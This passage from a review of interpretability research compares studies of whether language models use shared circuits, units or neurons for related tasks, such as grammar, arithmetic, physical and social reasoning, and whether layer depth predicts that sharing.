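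Ablating the selected units lowered grammatical accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. The units selected for a phenomenon therefore affect it in at least some models, but the team didn't ablate only the shared units to test whether that would impair several types of agreement at once.

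### From shared components to shared depths

Hanna and colleagues compared components rather than depths, and they didn't publish a depth profile for each task. A shared edge starts and ends at the same layers in both circuits, so the tasks that name capitals and countries must use many of the same layers. But two circuits can use the same layers without sharing any components. For example, one could use heads 3 and 7 at layer 20 while another uses heads 5 and 12. Every circuit also runs from the model's input to its output, so the circuits for all ten tasks cover much of the same range of depths.

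Researchers could test depth as a proxy directly, using the circuits the team has already found. For each task, they could count the edges that end at each layer, excluding those common to every task, and compare these profiles across tasks. If tasks with similar profiles also had a high IoU or high cross-task faithfulness, depth would be a useful guide to shared components in these models.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues examined depth in a separate search over the outputs of attention and MLP blocks. Units for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement were mostly in the final layers, which fits the proxy. But units for control and raising, constructions such as "Ana tried to leave" and "Ana seemed to leave", were also mostly in the final layers. Units for anaphor agreement were split between the first and last layers. Grouping units by depth would therefore put control and raising with two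 types of agreement and only partly include anaphor agreement.

Similar depth doesn't explain the overlap between types of agreement either. If two phenomena each drew their 1% of units at random from the last quarter of the layers, they would share about 4% of them. To reach 22% by chance, both would have to draw all their units from the same one or two layers of a 34-layer model. The two phenomena must therefore share particular units, although some of these may be the same coordinate counted at several layers because its value persists in the residual stream.

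The depths also depend on the method. Fu and colleagues used the same 67 phenomena and found that contrasts such as "hasn't" and "haven't" peaked earliest, whereas Kryvosheieva and colleagues found subject-verb agreement units mostly in the final layers and few syntactic units of any kind in the middle. One possible reason is that units that respond to a wrong verb need not help the model choose the right one. Fu and colleagues trained edits to change which sentence a model prefers, while Kryvosheieva and colleagues recorded activity at the end of a sentence that already contained the error.

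## Neurons for 46 tasks in four cognitive domains

An MLP block in a large model contains tens of thousands of neurons, so two tasks can both depend on the block at layer 40 without using any of the same neurons. A circuit made of whole blocks would show only that both tasks use that block. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues compared the individual neurons used for 46 tasks and found that tasks of the same kind share far more neurons than tasks of different kinds, even though the neurons for every kind of task are mostly in the same layers. Of the studies covered here, this one gives the most direct evidence on whether computations at similar depths are related.

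### A localiser borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists find the brain's language network with a *localiser*. People in a scanner read sentences and lists of non-words, and the regions that respond more to the sentences count as language regions. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this method to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, recorded the residual stream after every layer, and selected the 1% of coordinates that responded most reliably to sentences. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates in each, 1% is about 1,300 coordinates.

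The intact models all continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". With its language units ablated, Mistral 7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", whereas ablating the same number of random units left its answer unchanged. Across ten models, ablating only 0.125% of units noticeably lowered scores on three language benchmarks.

The approach worked less well for reasoning. The team found units for demanding thought by comparing hard arithmetic problems with easy ones, and units for theory of mind (working out what other people believe) by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Ablating these units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for demanding thought and four of ten for theory of mind.

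Hanna and colleagues object to the study's use of zero-ablation, which sets activations to zero, and raise the possible role of outlier neurons. Activations are seldom exactly zero, so zeroing them gives later layers inputs unlike those in training, and the resulting damage may not reflect what the ablated units normally do. The problem is worse if the selected units include outliers, whose activations are unusually large. Zeroing outliers could break a model regardless of what they respond to, and a random sample of units would contain few of them.

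The garbled output fits this objection, since a model that had lost only its grammar would presumably make grammatical mistakes instead of repeating "fool". But the objection applies only to the ablations. AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that the language units respond more to natural sentences than to equations or computer code, and that random units show a different pattern.

### Pairs of problems that differ in one detail

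Han and colleagues looked for neurons that affect the answer to a task, instead of neurons that respond to a type of text. Each task consists of *minimal pairs*, two versions of a problem that differ in one respect and have different answers.

| Domain | Tasks | What differs within a pair | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" or "The actress" | "stand" or "stands" |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | "132 - 129 =" or "130 - 129 =" | 3 or 1 |
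| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck or an iron chain dropped into water | "floats" or "sinks" |
| Social reasoning | 9 | "Ali just won the competition" or "Ali just lost the competition" | "joyful" or "sad" |

Nine of the formal tasks are in arithmetic, four are in logic, and seven are in computer code and simple algorithms. Each domain corresponds to a network in the human brain, although the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested many of these tasks on people in a scanner.

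The six models are instruction-tuned and have 24 to 123 billion parameters and 40 to 88 layers. For each model, the team kept only the tasks where the model answered both versions correctly on at least 60% of pairs, and only the pairs where it did so. Guessing would get both versions right on 25% of pairs.

They then scored every neuron in every MLP block with attribution patching, the same kind of estimate that Hanna and colleagues made for edges. If $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $m$ is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the alternative one, the neuron's attribution is

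$$a_i = \big(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}.$$

For "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =", $m$ is the score of "3" minus the score of "1". Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the first problem and 0.5 on the second, and each extra unit of activation raises $m$ by 0.4. Its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Replacing its activation on the first problem with its activation on the second would therefore reduce $m$ by about 0.6.

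A neuron that reacts strongly to the changed digit but has no influence on the answer gets a score of zero. A neuron with an activation of 5.0 on both problems also scores zero, even if the model couldn't subtract without it. The method finds the neurons that carry the difference between two problems but misses processing that both problems require equally.

The team summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and selected the neurons with the highest positive totals, up to 0.1% of the model's MLP neurons. This gave 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model. They scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt and did not score attention heads.

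### Shared neurons within and between domains

The average IoU was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains, and it was higher within domains in all six models. If the sets are equal in size, related tasks share only about 23% of their neurons and unrelated tasks about 6%. Two random sets of this size would have an IoU of only 0.05%, so even unrelated tasks overlap far more than they would by chance.

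The researchers sorted the tasks into four clusters using only their overlaps, to check whether the four intended domains would emerge. The clusters matched the domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. This index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that match no better than chance.

They tested the neurons' causal role by selecting the top neurons for one task and disturbing them while the model performed another. If the second task was about floating and sinking, for example, they gave the model the problem about the duck but set the selected neurons to their activations for the chain. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't. The table breaks down the results by the domain that supplied the neurons.

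| Domain | IoU within domain (%) | IoU with other domains (%) | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two kinds of accuracy loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

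Formal reasoning strongly influences the overall averages because it supplies 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks that share a domain. Some of those pairs are nearly the same task, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two numbers written as words. If each domain counted equally, the pattern would still hold but be a little weaker, with an overlap within domains of 11.4% instead of 12.9% and an accuracy loss of 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

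The accuracy losses also depend on the type of disturbance. Activations from the alternative problem push the model towards the wrong answer, which is harsher than only removing information. When the researchers instead set each neuron in Qwen2.5-32B to its average activation, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the loss within physical reasoning fell from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses within a domain were still larger than losses in other domains. But the 1.8-point loss suggests that the model can mostly do without the neurons that two physical tasks share, at least when no misleading activations replace theirs.

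The very small effect of language neurons on other domains seems to conflict with the earlier localiser study, in which AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that a model without its language units can't do any task presented in words. The type of disturbance explains little of the difference, because setting the language neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B still lowered performance in other domains by only 0.7 points. A better explanation is that the two studies selected units with different functions. Choosing between "stand" and "stands" requires neurons that track grammatical number, whereas reading a question about a duck requires whatever turns English words into a usable description of the situation. Both versions of each minimal pair need that second kind of processing, so most of it cancels out of the scores.

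### Could wording explain the groups?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social ones mention people and feelings. A model might therefore use the same neurons for tasks in the same domain just because their prompts have similar wording.

Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures. Sentence vectors from the SBERT model recovered the domains best, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39. Averaged GloVe word vectors reached 0.36, a count of distinctive words 0.12, and Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors 0.04. All are well below the 0.78 from neuron overlap.

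They also used regression to test whether being in the same domain predicts overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. It did with all four similarity measures, but the estimated effect was 0.14 standard deviations when they controlled for SBERT similarity, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three. The domain may therefore explain less when the similarity measure better captures the meaning of whole sentences, though one measure is too few to establish a trend.

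Another control repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The model got both versions right on 77% of the language pairs but on no more than 9% of pairs in any other domain, because it tended to give the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but barely separated the three kinds of reasoning. The prompts alone therefore aren't enough to produce the four groups in every model.

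But the GPT-2 results can't show which part of a successful model's processing produces the groups. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which gives two solved examples before the problem and requires a label such as "floats" or "sinks" as the answer. Part of the overlap between these tasks could come from neurons that match a new case to a labelled example, whatever the subject. GPT-2 mostly fails at this matching as well as at the physics. Three of the social tasks also include two solved examples, so researchers could check whether those three overlap with the physical tasks more than the other six social tasks do.

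Arithmetic raises a similar problem. Its answers are all numbers, so neurons that help choose between numbers would count towards every arithmetic task and towards code tasks that print a number. Some code tasks have words as answers, such as "win" or "banana". If these tasks overlapped with arithmetic as much as the numerical code tasks did, the form of the answer would be unlikely to explain the overlap.

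### The same layers, different neurons

The neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, but the domains have largely different neurons. Only language also has many neurons in the early layers. Han and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy in which language processing begins early and produces a representation of the problem that reasoning then uses.

The first part of this finding counts against the second half of the proxy claim. If arithmetic, physics and social reasoning all rely on neurons around the same depth, we can't tell whether two tasks belong to the same domain from the fact that both depend on those layers. Of the 1,035 possible pairs of tasks, 290 (28%) share a domain. If depth separated the language tasks perfectly from all the others but couldn't distinguish the three kinds of reasoning, 731 pairs would be at the same depth, and 290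 of those (40%) would share a domain. Two tasks at the same depth would then be only 1.4 times as likely to share a domain as a pair chosen at random. Even this rough estimate is too favorable to depth, because many of the language neurons are in the middle-to-late layers too.

Shared depth also can't explain the overlap between related tasks. If two tasks drew all their neurons at random from the same layer of an 80-layer model, their IoU would be about 4%. The observed IoU is 12.9%, about three times that, even though the neurons are spread over many layers. Related tasks must therefore share particular neurons. The edits by Fu and colleagues also suggest this, since grammatical phenomena clustered by category even when they peaked at many different depths.

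The second part of the finding, that only language neurons appear early, is less secure. A neuron can score high only if its activation at the last token differs between the two versions of a problem. If both versions end in the same token, such as an equals sign, attention has to move the difference there from earlier in the prompt. The work on factual recall suggests that much of this happens in the middle of a model or later. Early neurons would then score close to zero at the last token, even if the early layers contributed a lot at other tokens.

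In several language tasks, though, the changed word is at or near the end of the prompt. The agreement prompts "The actresses" and "The actress" end in the changed word, as do the prompts in two determiner tasks, which end in "that" or "those". In a third determiner task, only an adjective separates the changed word from the answer. Unless the prompt template adds words after these, neurons in the first layer can already respond to the difference. Early neurons might therefore appear for language because of the changed word's position, not because language is processed first. Repeating the agreement task with longer subjects, such as "The actresses near the old theatre", would be a simple test. If the early neurons disappeared, position would be the likely explanation for their appearance in the original task.

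Cancellation makes the proposed hierarchy harder to support because it hides most of the early-layer processing involved in reading a physics problem. The early neurons in the results come from tasks on topics such as agreement and plurals, and the analysis doesn't show that reasoning tasks use them. Showing this would require tracing connections from those neurons to the reasoning neurons in later layers.

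Leaving out attention heads could also distort the depth profiles. Heads bring information to the last token, and MLP neurons there can only process what has already arrived. If physical and social reasoning relied on heads at quite different depths, but both finished with MLP neurons in the later layers, their profiles would look the same.

The published depth data are also too coarse to compare individual tasks. The paper has one plot of each domain's neurons, averaged over six models, and the supplement doesn't break down layer distributions by task. If arithmetic peaked at a relative depth of 0.55 and logic at 0.75, for example, the combined curve for formal reasoning would show only a broad hump. Averaging over models could also hide differences between domains, if physical reasoning lay slightly below social reasoning in some models and slightly above it in others.

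The plot also puts any neuron that serves two or more domains into a separate "shared" category. The four domain curves therefore can't have neurons in common, so the evidence that the neurons are distinct has to come from the overlap figures. The existing data would allow a finer comparison, because each task has a list of at least 1,311 neurons in every model that passed it, and each neuron's layer is known. Counting them by layer would show whether related tasks have more similar depth profiles than unrelated ones, including among the three kinds of reasoning.

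### Ten tasks and 46 tasks

The results of Han and colleagues' 46-task study and Hanna and colleagues' ten-task study differ less than their conclusions suggest. Han and colleagues conclude that models are organised into modules like those of the brain, while Hanna and colleagues found no unified network for formal language when they measured overlap. Overlap within a group of tasks is about the same in both, with a mean of 12.9% in the 46-task study and medians of 15% and 11% for the two groups in the ten-task study. Overlap between groups differs more, at 3.0% in the 46-task study and 11% in the ten-task study.

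One explanation Han and colleagues offer is that the earlier study put many different abilities into a single "functional" category. That might affect overlap within the category, but it doesn't explain the gap between language and everything else. If we merge formal, physical and social reasoning into one group using Han and colleagues' own averages, the overlap would be about 8% within that group, 9.9% within language, and only 1.0% between the two. Language would still be very clearly separate in these models, whereas the ten-task study found as much overlap between its two groups as within one of them.

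The unit of comparison probably matters more, since two tasks can share an edge but use different neurons at either end. The circuits also include attention heads and computation at earlier tokens, which may be more general than the choice of answer at the last token. But excluding the edges of the shared MLP backbone barely changed the overlap between circuits, so coarse units are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

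The threshold matters too, as Han and colleagues show by varying it:

| Share of neurons selected | IoU within domains (%) | IoU between domains (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 1.4 |

When each set contains 5% of neurons, the overlaps are close to those between circuits in the ten-task study. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets of 5% would have an IoU of only 2.6%, so chance explains a small part of the rise. The neurons with the most influence on an answer seem to be fairly specialised, while lower-ranked neurons are used in many kinds of task.

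The choice of threshold therefore matters. The circuits had to be large enough to reproduce 85% of the model's performance, so they included components of moderate importance, which may be the ones that different tasks share. The 46-task study fixed the number of neurons in advance and didn't check how much of each task they could perform. The selected 0.1% may represent the specialised part of the computation well but not the whole. Selecting neurons until they reached 85% faithfulness on each task would allow a much fairer comparison. The studies also ranked components differently, since the circuits could include edges that make the right answer less likely, while the neuron sets couldn't include neurons with that effect.

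The two studies also differ in model size, with 2 to 8 billion parameters in the ten-task study and 24 to 123 billion in the later one. Specialisation may emerge only in larger models, but the later study's results show no trend with size. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them was 3.5 in the model with 24 billion parameters, 5.9 in one of those with 32 billion, 3.5 in the one with 70 billion and 4.3 in the largest. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found units quite specialised for grammatical agreement in models with at most 7.2 billion parameters. Running the neuron analysis on Llama 3 8B, which the ten-task study included, would help separate the effects of size and method.

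The two studies' results are more similar for behaviour than for overlap. In both, the components for one task had more effect on tasks of the same kind than on other tasks. Tests of behaviour give more weight to the components that most affect the answer, and in the 46-task study those components are also the most specialised.
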